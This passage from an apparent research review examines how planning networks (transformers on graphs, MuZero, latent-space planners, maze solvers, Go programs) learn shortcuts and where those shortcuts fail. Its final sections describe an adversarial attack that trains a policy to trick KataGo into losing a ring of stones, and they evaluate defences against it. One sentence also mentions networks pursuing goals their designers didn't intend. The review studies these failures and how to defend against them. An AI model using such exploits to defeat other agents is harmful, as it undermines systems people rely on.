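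The small transformer's limit also helps explain the original failure. The shortest arms in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graphs had five nodes including the start, or four as counted here, just beyond what the small transformer could learn.

The larger models could carry out longer computations than they could learn by training on them directly. Models trained on arms of six, seven or eight nodes never did better than guessing, but those trained on arms of five could solve some problems with arms of up to eight. When the arms were too long for them, they usually named a node on the correct arm that was too close to the goal, as you would expect if they were tracing the path back from the goal and ran out of steps. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write down the backward steps solved arms of 20 nodes after only 20 training updates.

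Easy examples let a model learn a short chain of steps and then extend it. Random trees contain goals at many depths, which is probably one reason Brinkmann and colleagues' network learned to plan from ordinary next-token training.

Changing what the model has to predict can also help. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict several future tokens at once, though the models still generated one token at a time in use. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, training the models to predict two tokens raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with half a million training examples.

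They explained the gain using a two-layer model on graphs with three-node arms. The extra output is trained to predict the last node of the path from the first layer, which directly teaches that layer to attend to the goal. The second layer then only has to find the edge that leads to the goal. With next-token training alone, neither layer improves the answer much until the other has learned its part. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer.

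The method also helped on binary trees, where the path branches at every intermediate node and copying the next edge isn't enough, so it does more than remove the Clever Hans cheat. However, next-token training also began to work on these trees with enough data or a large enough model.

Other training objectives also overcome the failure on equal arms. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that a transformer that also learns to predict its next internal state solved nearly 100% of cases. *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026) tested models that can fill in a path in any order. Most of the model types solved graphs with five arms of five nodes, but only orders that start from the goal gave a robust training signal, and some runs never found such an order.

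### Writing the search down

If a network can write intermediate steps, it can spread a search over many forward passes. Depth-first search is a natural way to do this. It keeps moving to a child it hasn't visited, backs up to try another branch when it gets stuck, and stops when it finds the goal.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough to choose every step. The first layer copies each token into the position after it, so the position of an edge's target also contains its source, as in the tree network. The second layer can then pick out the edges that leave the current node and exclude children already visited. For a graph of N nodes, the necessary width (the number of attention heads × the length of the activations × their numerical precision) grows only slightly faster than N. With a single layer, it has to grow with N², because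 the last position must receive enough information to match the sources and targets by itself.

Further layers allow the network to see whether the goal lies within a certain distance before it commits to a branch. With k layers, where k is at least 3, this distance is

1 + 2^(k−3)

which is 2 steps for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. The network is then a mixture of search and look-ahead, since it explores step by step but avoids a wrong turn when it can see far enough. A longer view doesn't guarantee a shorter search on every graph, as Ma and Sojoudi point out.

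They also proved that a two-layer transformer can learn depth-first search from suitable training examples and then apply it to new graphs. But the proof assumes an idealised form of training and a symmetrical curriculum. Saparov and colleagues found that three-layer networks learned to continue a depth-first search at every graph size tested, but needed more training for larger graphs. Bigger networks learned from fewer examples but used more computation overall.

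A network that writes its steps can also make an illegal move, such as stepping to a node with no edge from the current one. Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, trained transformers to output a special token after such a move. Restarting whenever this token appeared made the models more reliable on graphs, mazes and number puzzles. This corrects routes with illegal moves, but a legal route that leads to a dead end would pass the check.

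### Choosing by distance

Transformers can find paths without following edges one at a time. Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, trained two-layer networks to find shortest paths in undirected graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Their best network was right on 99.42% of a test set made up of graphs it hadn't seen in training. The network seems to place the graph's edges in a space where edges near each other in the graph are close together, then choose the edge closest to the goal, rather than working backward from it.

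The natural way to describe this space uses the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph. It joins two of these nodes if the original edges share an endpoint. Suppose there are two routes from S to G, one through A and a longer one through B and C:

```
S --- A --- G
|           |
B --------- C
```

The graph has five edges: SA, AG, GC, CB and BS. Each shares an endpoint with the next, and BS shares S with SA, so the line graph is also a ring of five nodes.

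The normalised Laplacian is a matrix that describes these connections. Its entry for two nodes i and j of the line graph is

- 1 if i = j
- −1/√(dᵢ dⱼ) if they are neighbours, where d is a node's number of neighbours
- 0 otherwise

Every node in the ring has two neighbours, so the matrix is

| | SA | AG | GC | CB | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 | −½ |
| AG | −½ | 1 | −½ | 0 | 0 |
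| GC | 0 | −½ | 1 | −½ | 0 |
| CB | 0 | 0 | −½ | 1 | −½ |
| BS | −½ | 0 | 0 | −½ | 1 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per edge, that the matrix merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change gradually across the graph, so they work as coordinates. The smallest eigenvalue is always zero and is of no use here. The next smallest is 0.69, and two eigenvectors share it. Together they place the five edges at the corners of a regular pentagon:

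| | SA | AG | GC | CB | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Second coordinate | 0 | 0.95 | 0.59 | −0.59 | −0.95 |

Cohen and colleagues turned this into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation. At each step, it measures the distance from every edge at the current node to every edge at the goal, then follows the current node's edge from the closest pair. At S, the distance from SA to AG is 1.18, the side of the pentagon. The other three distances (SA to GC, BS to AG, and BS to GC) are all 1.90, so the algorithm moves to A. There, AG is an edge of both the current node and the goal, so the smallest distance is zero and the algorithm moves to G.

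With only the first coordinate, the algorithm would start along the longer route, because BS and AG would both be at 0.31 and the distance between them would be zero. In the study, one eigenvector was enough for about 80% of graphs, and the others needed more. The algorithm solved 99.32% of the test set, but this seems to depend on choosing the number of eigenvectors separately for each graph, so a fixed version might do worse.

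Two observations suggest that the network uses this algorithm. In the second layer, some attention heads attend to the edges at the current node and others to the edges at the goal. After the first layer, the distances between the network's representations of edges closely match the spectral distances, with a correlation of 0.92 in one comparison. Cohen and colleagues averaged the network's distances over 100 shuffled versions of each graph, so the match may be weaker in a single forward pass.

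They also predicted that a network would need at least as many activations per token as the graph has edges (up to 45). Networks with 64 learned the task, while one with 32 failed unless the graphs were limited to about 25 edges. The prediction is useful, but other algorithms might also need more activations for graphs with more edges. The study didn't change the embedding to see whether the network took a different route, and similar accuracy doesn't show that the network and the algorithm make the same mistakes. The evidence for this mechanism is therefore weaker than the evidence for backward chaining in trees.

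The network's failures fit a method based on approximate distances. They usually occurred when many routes were only slightly longer than the shortest one, such as five nodes instead of four. The longest paths weren't necessarily the hardest, though they would be if the network followed edges and ran out of layers.

Choosing the nearest option at every step resembles what the greedy searcher did on the grid with a dead end, where it failed because straight-line distance ignores walls. Spectral distance is computed from the graph's connections, so it takes most obstacles into account before the first move. Choosing moves by spectral distance is still a heuristic shortcut, but a much better one, and its typical mistake is a slightly longer route.

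### A graph stored in the weights

In most of these experiments, the network reads a new graph with each problem. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues instead trained transformers to memorise the edges of a single large graph (*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, 2025). The graph again had arms of equal length around a root. The network was given only the leaf at the end of an arm and had to find the path to it from the root.

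The training data contained every edge, but complete paths for only some of the arms. On the remaining arms, the networks found the first step with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of as many as 50,000 nodes. They did so even when trained only on the edges and on the first step of 75% of the paths. The same kind of model had failed at nearly the same task on tiny graphs supplied in the input.

The result is hard to explain if the network stores edges as separate facts. In such an associative memory, the score for going from node u to node v is

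score(u, v) = Φ(u) · W Φ(v)

where Φ(u) is the list of numbers that represents u, and the matrix W records which pairs are joined. The lists themselves can be arbitrary. To find the first step from a leaf ten edges away, the network would have to learn a chain of ten look-ups, the same obstacle as in the original task.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues found a different arrangement, which they call geometric memory. In its simplest form, the score is

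score(u, v) = Φ(u) · Φ(v)

and the lists reflect where the nodes are in the whole graph. In the trained networks, the leaf and the first node of the same arm had similar representations, although they never appeared together in the edge data. Suppose all the nodes on an arm lie near one vector of length 1, and the vectors for different arms are perpendicular. A leaf then scores about 1 with the first node of its own arm and about 0 with the others. The network can choose the first step with one comparison, however long the arm is.

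This geometry appeared even when the network trained only on single edges, so it doesn't arise only from training on path-finding. The network also has enough room to store the graph without compressing it. With about 400 numbers per node, one layer could store roughly 400² = 160,000 associations, while a tree of 50,000 nodes has about 100,000 edges counted in both directions. On small graphs, training could find an associative solution in two steps but took about 100 to find the geometry, which isn't much more compact for these graphs.

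Eigenvectors may again be part of the answer. If A is the graph's adjacency matrix, A^10 describes connections over ten steps, and its eigenvalues are those of A raised to the tenth power. An eigenvalue of 2 is only a third larger than one of 1.5, but after ten steps it is about 18 times as large. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues therefore describe the graph's large-scale structure. In a very simple two-layer model, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training kept these eigenvectors and gradually removed the rest, even though no size limit required this. They have only a partial proof of why this happens, and it doesn't explain why a deeper network learns geometry rather than the associative memory it could also use. The geometry in transformers was less orderly than in the simple model, so transformers probably use a mixture of geometry and associative memory.

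### Shortcut or precomputed solution?

Geometric memory replaces a ten-step computation with one comparison, as a shortcut might. For the memorised graph, this comparison can be right every time, even for paths the network has never seen, which the lookup table for the small grid does not cover. This report calls a rule that never fails an efficient solution rather than a shortcut. Training has in effect worked out the long-range connections once and stored the result, much as a navigation service might compute distances between cities in advance.

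How well transformers learn to tell whether a path exists depends on the graph. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) reports nearly perfect accuracy on grids and poor generalisation on graphs made of separate chains. It attributes this to the fact that a grid fits into a space of few dimensions. For instance, if all edges point right or down, one node can reach another exactly when the other's row and column numbers are at least as large, so two coordinates per node are enough to determine whether a path exists. Separate chains have no such simple layout. A network that relied on a low-dimensional map for them would be using a shortcut, because two nodes could be close on the map without a path between them.

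Noroozizadeh and colleagues likewise describe retrieval from geometric memory as approximate and warn that it may produce false associations between nodes that merely lie close together. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) found a related arrangement for ordinary facts, in which the network represents each subject as a blend of its attributes and a later part of the network selects the requested one. False associations may therefore also occur outside artificial graphs.

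Changing the graph would be the clearest way to tell a stored solution from a search. Suppose someone cuts two arms in the middle and swaps their outer halves. A network that traces edges back from the leaf would find the new route as soon as it had learned the two changed edges. A network that relies on geometry would have to move every node in both outer halves, and until then it would start down the old arm. For this reason, Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that facts stored geometrically will be hard to edit, though they haven't tested this on their large graphs. Cohen and colleagues' networks avoid the problem by building a new map from the edges in each input, but they have done so only for graphs of up to 10 nodes.

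## What shortcuts arise when planning uses a learned latent space?

Some planners use a latent space by design, unlike the networks in the previous section, which developed their geometric maps of graphs without being designed to plan by distance. An encoder turns each state into a vector, and the planner then either searches with a learned transition model or moves to whichever neighbouring state has a vector closest to the goal's. Either way, the planner solves a learned version of the problem, and a plan that looks good in that version can fail in the real one.

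### What MuZero's model predicts

MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search without knowing the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), which introduced it, describes its main idea as predicting only those aspects of the future that matter for planning. It uses three functions:

z₀ = h(observation)

(uₖ, zₖ₊₁) = g(zₖ, aₖ)

(pₖ, vₖ) = f(zₖ)

The encoder h turns the current observation into a vector z₀. The transition model g takes a vector and an action, and predicts the reward u and the next vector. The function f estimates the policy p and the value v from any vector. The search starts at z₀ and uses g in place of the rules.

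Training takes a stretch of a recorded game, applies g to the actions that were played, and minimises

loss = sum over K steps of (reward error + policy error + value error)

In the experiments below, K is 5 or 10. The targets are the actual rewards, the share of search visits each action received, and an estimate of the eventual return. The loss does not compare zₖ with the encoding of the real state k steps later, so two positions with the same future rewards, policies and values can share a vector even if they look different. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects a variant of this loss to value equivalence, which requires a model only to predict the correct values for a given set of policies.

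Small errors can grow quickly when g is applied to its own output. Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 and also increases the existing error by 20%. The total is 0.07 after 5 steps and 1.87 after 20. If each step reduced the existing error by 20% instead, the total would never exceed 0.05. Both models are equally accurate over one step, so one-step accuracy is weak evidence of accuracy over long plans.

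### Unfamiliar actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real game gave.

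The model was very accurate over short horizons for the policy that had produced the training data. Its error grew with each step, although no test was longer than the K steps used in training. He and colleagues also tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences that MuZero was less likely to choose.

In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training made large errors when they evaluated the better policies that the same agents learned later. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because a five-step horizon is too short for the policies' rewards to differ much. These errors are a problem for planning, because planning improves a policy by finding good actions that the policy doesn't yet favour.

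He and colleagues tested how much the model contributes to planning by replacing the value function with random rollouts inside the model and giving every action the same prior probability. This "free search" worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the real rules, and it failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When the learned policy guided the search again, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

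The test is harsh because rollouts in Lunar Lander could last 128 steps, while training had covered 10. The rollouts also consisted of random actions, which the model predicts worst. When it used its value function, MuZero performed substantially better by planning than by following its policy directly. The experiment therefore shows that the model is a poor general simulator, but it doesn't show that planning with the model is useless.

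It also suggests that the policy has a second function, which is to keep the search where the model is reliable. In Cart Pole, the model made smaller errors on the action sequences that a policy-guided search explored than on those that a free search explored. However, a policy-guided search neglects unusual actions that might be better. In this respect the model is a heuristic shortcut for the rules of the game, and one can identify the sequences where it is likely to fail by their low probability under the policy.

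### How far search compensates

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero with a decoder, a network that turns latent vectors back into pictures of the board or screen. They studied 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row), and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. In the board games, the predicted positions stayed close to the real ones over long rollouts, though stones were blurred after 20 steps. In the Atari games, the predictions stayed close to the real game for about five steps, the rollout length used in training, and then drifted.

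The decoded pictures are imperfect evidence of what the vectors contain. In Breakout, the ball was missing even when the decoder worked from a fresh encoding of the real screen. The encoder may have ignored the ball, or the decoder may have omitted it because it covers so few pixels. Training the decoder with the rest of the model also encouraged the vectors to retain visual detail. An ordinary MuZero is trained without a decoder, so its vectors may contain less.

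Monte Carlo tree search averages the values of many predicted states, which can cancel errors. If three estimates are off by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, their average is right. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 predicted states were much more accurate than single estimates. In Pong, averaging made no difference, apparently because the errors all had the same sign. A bias shared by all moves leaves their ranking unchanged, but overrating some moves more than others can change it. Guei and colleagues argue that the search still converges on the best move, but their argument requires the average error to approach zero, which it doesn't do for a move that the model consistently overrates.

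The search also works despite some impossible positions. In Gomoku, the tree included stones placed on occupied points and moves made after the game was over. The value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps beyond the end of the game, so these branches did little harm.

More search didn't always improve MuZero's play. In Go and Gomoku, it played better with more simulations per move, and in Pong its score stayed the same. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, its performance fell once simulations reached the thousands, possibly because larger trees reach further into states that the model predicts badly. MuZero encodes the real observation afresh before each move, so errors from one search don't carry over into the next.

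### A distance that recognises the level

A planner that uses distance needs an encoder φ that places states close together when few steps separate them:

d(s, g) = ‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖

Contrastive learning trains such an encoder from recorded episodes. It pulls a state s towards a later state s⁺ from the same episode, and pushes it away from other states, called negatives, which usually come from other episodes. With a single negative s⁻, a simple version of the loss is

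loss = −ln [ e^(−d(s, s⁺)) / ( e^(−d(s, s⁺)) + e^(−d(s, s⁻)) ) ]

Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) found in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* that this procedure fails in Sokoban. Each episode has its own wall layout, so the encoder can identify which states come from the same episode from the walls alone, without learning anything about progress.

A small example shows why training favours this. Suppose one encoder records only the level, outputting 0 for every state in level A and 10 for every state in level B. Another records only progress, outputting the number of steps taken so far. Let s be the start of level A, and s⁺ the state one step later. The table gives the loss for two choices of negative.

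| What the encoder records | Negative: level B after 1 step | Negative: level A after 4 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Level only | 0.00005 | 0.69 |
| Progress only | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Guessing would give a loss of 0.69 (ln 2). With negatives from other levels, the first encoder's loss is almost perfect, but the encoder is useless for planning because it puts every state in level A at distance zero from the goal. The second encoder does well only when the negative comes from the same level.

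Ziarko and colleagues therefore changed how they sample the training data. They take more than one pair from each episode in a batch, usually two, so that some negatives come from the same level at a different time. They justify this by splitting a state X into a part that changes and a context C that stays constant during an episode. If all negatives shared the context, training would raise a lower bound on

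I(X; X⁺) − I(X⁺; C)

where I(X; X⁺) is the information that a state gives about a later one, and I(X⁺; C) is the information that the later state gives about the context. In practice a mixture works better, and using only negatives from the same episode made the results worse.

The encoder still has to use the walls, because a wall can turn a short route into a long one. The new sampling removes only the benefit of using them to identify the episode.

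With ordinary training in Sokoban, the encoder almost immediately reached nearly 100% accuracy at picking out the true later state, but its distances correlated only weakly with the actual number of steps. The new sampling lowered training accuracy and raised the correlation. In 96 short training runs on 12-by-12 levels, this correlation predicted the search's success rate well (0.89), so it is a better guide to planning than training accuracy. Ziarko and colleagues' evidence comes from comparing encoders and from the effect of the new sampling. They didn't edit the wall information inside a trained encoder to see whether the planner's moves changed.

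### Solving puzzles by distance alone

Ziarko and colleagues also tested the distances without a search. At each step, the program used the known rules to list the neighbouring states and moved to the one closest to the goal, avoiding states it had already visited. Within 6,000 steps, this greedy method solved every Rubik's Cube in the test and nearly every instance of three other puzzles.

The solutions were long, averaging 448.7 moves for the Cube, compared with 1,830.3 for an encoder trained in the ordinary way. No position needs more than 26 moves, and methods for human beginners take about 100. Best-first search with the same distances found solutions averaging about 57 moves, but solved only 63% of the cubes within a budget of 6,000 states. When the search also counted the moves already made, as A* does, the average fell to as low as 29 moves, but the share solved fell to 33%.

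Some error is unavoidable, because no arrangement of points in ordinary space can reproduce the Cube's distances. Four quarter turns of one face take the Cube through states A, B, C and D and back to A. Neighbours in this ring are one move apart, and opposite states are two moves apart. Since A and C are at distance 2 and B is at distance 1 from both, B must be halfway between them. D must be at that same point for the same reason, although B and D should be two moves apart.

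On the Cube, such errors only add extra moves, because every move can be undone. In Sokoban they can be permanent, and the greedy method had a low success rate there. Ziarko and colleagues think the likely cause is dead ends. This kind of distance is the same in both directions, so a position with a box in a corner can appear one step from a good position even when no sequence of moves leads back. Whether moves are reversible therefore partly predicts when the shortcut of moving greedily by learned distance will fail.

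### Straightening the latent space

Robotics researchers often use a planner that tries out action sequences in a transition model and looks for one whose final latent vector is close to the goal's. This works badly if the path to the goal is curved in latent space. Suppose the path follows three quarters of a circle with radius 1. The straight-line distance to the goal is 1.41 at the start and 2 after a third of the path, so a planner that tries to reduce this distance would reject the right direction.

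Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, examined this geometry directly. They drew maps of a maze that showed the latent distance from each position to the goal, and compared them with the true number of steps, which they computed with A*. In DINOv2, a standard image encoder, the distances reflected how similar two images looked, not how far apart the positions were. To correct this, the team added a penalty for changes of direction:

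penalty = 1 − cos(zₜ₊₁ − zₜ, zₜ₊₂ − zₜ₊₁)

The cosine is 1 when two successive steps through latent space point the same way. After training with this penalty, the maps closely matched the true distances. With one type of encoder, the penalty raised the success rate in a U-shaped maze from 44% to 94% for a planner that fixes all its actions in advance.

When the goal was 50 steps away instead of 25, straightening still helped greatly in a larger maze but made no clear difference in PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. In one failed attempt, the transition model's predicted sequence no longer matched what happened in the simulator, an error that a good distance measure can't correct.

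Wang and colleagues also built a maze where touching the right-hand wall moves the agent instantly to the left side. In the example they show, the planner used this link, which a distance measure based on appearance would miss. The example is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the planner succeeds.

Straighter paths don't always make planning easier. *How Latent Transition Geometry Matters for Planning in World Models* (Zhu, Li and Zhu, 2026) varied the strength of the same penalty on four tasks: PushT, moving between two rooms, reaching with a jointed arm, and moving a cube with a robot. The figures are success rates in percent.

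| Task | No penalty | Best setting | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 90.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Cube | 76.7 | 87.3 | 87.3 |
| Arm | 82.3 | 88.0 | 84.3 |
| PushT | 94.7 | 95.3 | 20.7 |

The penalty makes the predicted future less sensitive to the choice of action. If sensitivity falls too far, different action sequences end at almost the same vector, and the planner can hardly distinguish good sequences from bad ones. But the loss of sensitivity doesn't fully explain planning performance, since it was larger on the cube task, where planning improved, than in a PushT model that had become much worse. Planning also depends on which differences between the predicted outcomes remain. As the penalty increased, a larger share of the remaining differences lay in the direction of the goal.

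Zhu and colleagues then tested causation by keeping a trained model's weights fixed and rescaling how strongly the non-linear part of its predictions distinguished between actions. This changed which action sequences the planner selected and how often it succeeded, although the effect varied between tasks. Most of this work instead compares success rates before and after retraining, which is weaker evidence because retraining changes many things besides the geometry. *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning* (2026) also reports that the effect of explicit straightening depends on the environment.

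### Learned estimates inside an explicit search

A search that knows the real rules avoids drift, but learned estimates can still send it the wrong way. DeepCubeA, a Rubik's Cube solver from 2019, is an early example. It learned a value function by looking one step ahead, which in terms of distance means repeatedly updating

estimate(s) ← 1 + smallest estimate among the neighbours of s

and it used the result to guide a search. Taking the smallest estimate favours errors that make a state look too close. If two neighbours are both 10 moves from the goal and the network estimates 9 and 11, the new estimate for s is 10 instead of 11. Ziarko and colleagues included DeepCubeA in their comparison, but measured only how many puzzles it solved, so the results don't show which features its estimates depended on.

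Chrestien and colleagues point out another flaw in training on solved problems. A network can predict the remaining cost perfectly for every state on a solution and still mislead A*, because the training data don't cover states off the solution. If the network happens to give one of those states a low estimate, A* expands it first.

Feng, Gomes and Selman (2022), in *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks*, measured such errors on Sokoban levels designed by people, with about 20 boxes on average. They trained a network on solutions from a conventional solver, then used its policy and value estimates in a best-first search that expands the state with the lowest

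f = (g + h) / p

where g and h have the same meaning as in A*, with the value function supplying h, and p is the policy's probability for the last move. With 32,000 expansions per level, the search solved 50.0% of the test levels. With g + h alone it solved 25.0%, and with 1/p alone 44.6%, so the policy contributed more than the value estimate did.

A test on dead ends helps explain the difference. A network passed if it ranked the next state on a known solution above every unsolvable neighbouring state.

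| | Training levels | Test levels | Hard levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 93% | 81% | 68% |
| Value | 41% | 38% | 37% |

The comparison favours the policy, which learned to choose the next move in a solution. The value function learned only from states on solutions, so its training data contained no dead ends. The value function's low score even on the training levels fits the gap Chrestien and colleagues describe.

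In the search trees that Feng and colleagues examined, these errors slowed the search significantly in only a few places. The network usually chose the right successor immediately, or the search wasted fewer than five states before recovering. But at rare "critical nodes", a wrong choice led into an enormous subtree with no solution nearby.

The result is a strange distribution of search times. Feng and colleagues ran the search 200 times on each level, randomly switching off parts of the network to vary its estimates. On some levels, more than 90% of the runs found no solution within 300,000 expansions, but a few found one quickly, a pattern they call a left heavy tail. Other levels had a right heavy tail, where most runs were short and a few were extremely long. Left heavy tails were more common on the hard levels.

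They explain the left tail with a simple model. Suppose a level has 10 critical nodes and the network chooses correctly at each with probability 0.5. On average, one run in 1,024 chooses correctly at all of them. If a successful run needs 1,000 expansions, restarting after every 1,000 would take about a million expansions on average to solve the level. A run that continues after a mistake may have to explore a subtree whose size grows exponentially with its depth. More generally, if a level of size n has log₂ n critical nodes, the chance of a run with no mistakes is 0.5^(log₂ n) = 1/n, so the average number of restarts grows only in proportion to n.

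Feng and colleagues counted fruitless subtrees in 300 solved levels and found that large ones were much rarer than small ones, as the model requires. This doesn't establish that the number of critical nodes grows logarithmically with level size, which would require comparing levels of different sizes. The results also supported the prediction about restarts. Once the budget reached about 2,000 expansions, splitting it between two runs solved more levels than a single long run, and from about 5,000, five runs solved more than two.

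## Where do learned shortcuts fail?

A wrong answer identifies a shortcut only if the shortcut predicts that answer, as the degree rule did for two separate cliques. Networks also fail for other reasons. The Sokoban network fails on large levels because its route activations fade, and Leela sometimes discards a solution found in its middle layers. The input may also be unfamiliar, or the network may be competently pursuing a goal its designers didn't intend. To separate these causes, researchers change one thing at a time, such as the problem's size, its structure, or the network's computing time.

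### Larger mazes and mazes with loops

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested two maze solvers from 2022 in this way. Both take a picture of a maze and return a picture of the path from start to target. DT-Net is a recurrent network, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly and can run longer on a harder maze. PI-Net is an implicit network, which computes a state that another pass through its block of layers would leave unchanged. Their training mazes were all 9 by 9 pixels, had no loops, and started at a dead end.

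With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze, up to 99 by 99 pixels. PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but got worse on those larger than 59 by 59.

DT-Net's accuracy fell quickly as the mazes gained loops, and running it for more than 30 iterations didn't help. The same network does improve with more iterations on large mazes, so too little computation can't explain the failure on mazes with loops.

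The wrong answers suggested a rule called dead-end filling. It fills in any open cell, other than the start and the target, that has only one open neighbour, and repeats this until no such cell is left. The cells that remain open are the answer.

```
Without a loop      With a loop
S  .  .  G          S  .  .  .  G
#  .  #  #          #  .  #  .  #
#  .  .  #          #  .  .  .  #
```

In the left maze, the rule fills the bottom-right cell, then the one beside it, then the one above that. This leaves only the top row, which is the correct path. In the right maze, every open cell other than S and G has at least two open neighbours, so the rule fills nothing and returns the whole loop along with the path.

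DT-Net makes this mistake too. Knutson and colleagues ran dead-end filling on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and DT-Net's output matched it on 98.8% of them. The shared errors are more informative than the shared correct answers, because any correct method gives the same answer on a maze without loops. Dead-end filling is a heuristic shortcut for finding shortest paths. It needs only local information and never compares routes, so it fails when there is more than one.

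DT-Net stops matching dead-end filling when the start is not a dead end. Dead-end filling still solves such mazes, but on 9-by-9 mazes DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Errors became more common as the start had more open neighbours, but otherwise had no clear pattern. In every training maze, the start was a dead end, so unfamiliar input is a plausible cause. The failure shows that DT-Net has learned only to approximate dead-end filling, but it doesn't show what the network does instead.

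Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes that included some loops, created by opening walls at random. Opening each wall with a probability of just 1% greatly improved overall accuracy, especially for DT-Net. However, the retrained networks still did not learn a general method. They became worse at larger mazes, and their mistakes no longer resembled those of any algorithm the team could identify.

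### Rings of stones in Go

Some of the strongest Go programs also fail on a shape that closes on itself. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group is alive if the opponent can't capture it, so judging which groups are alive is central to evaluating a position.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a policy and a value function with Monte Carlo tree search. The adversary learned only from games against a frozen copy of KataGo, and used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

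The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a smaller group of the adversary's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness and not by being stronger at Go.

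People can also learn to deliberately create the situations in which KataGo fails. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is normally an overwhelming advantage.

KataGo lost less often with more search, but it still lost most games. In 2022, the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo's search made 4,096 visits per move, already enough to play well beyond human strength. The adversary won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million. Looking further ahead can correct a bad estimate, but if the network misjudges the ring until just before its capture, nearly every position the search evaluates on the way will look safe.

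### What rule might KataGo be using?

KataGo's developer suggested that the network uses a local rule to evaluate whether groups of stones are alive, and that this rule doesn't generalise to larger groups. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports this idea and tests part of it.

A local rule could go wrong on a ring of stones. Suppose the rule counts the empty points beside each stone and adds them to a running total passed from stone to stone. In a line of stones with three empty points, the total at the last stone is 3, which is correct. In a ring with three empty points, the total returns to the stone where it began, and the rule counts the same points again. The total is 6 after the second lap and 9 after the third, so the group looks safer than it is. This example is hypothetical, and neither study reports finding such a counter in KataGo.

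The internal evidence is limited. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a position with a ring to its activations on a position where changing one stone broke the ring. The activations differed strongly in a few channels at layer 26, but not in earlier layers to a comparable degree. When KataGo's developer later trained the program on ring positions, the same channels changed in a similar way. These channels are therefore probably involved in the error, but the comparison doesn't show what they compute. Many different rules could produce the same reaction to a broken ring.

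The developer had suspected that the local rule came from KataGo's convolutional design, in which each operation combines only nearby points. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players, but a fine-tuned adversary still beat it with rings in 78% of games. It misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11. The error therefore does not require convolution, though a transformer could still learn a local rule from similar training. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never have to defend a ring.

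### Defences against the ring attack

The other defences added examples of the attack to training. From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's self-play games from ring positions, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. Both methods worked well against known attacks, so Tseng's team trained new adversaries against the defended programs.

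| Program | Adversary | Visits per move by the program | Adversary's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| After nine rounds of defence | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81 |
| After nine rounds of defence | Newly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4 |
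| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78 |

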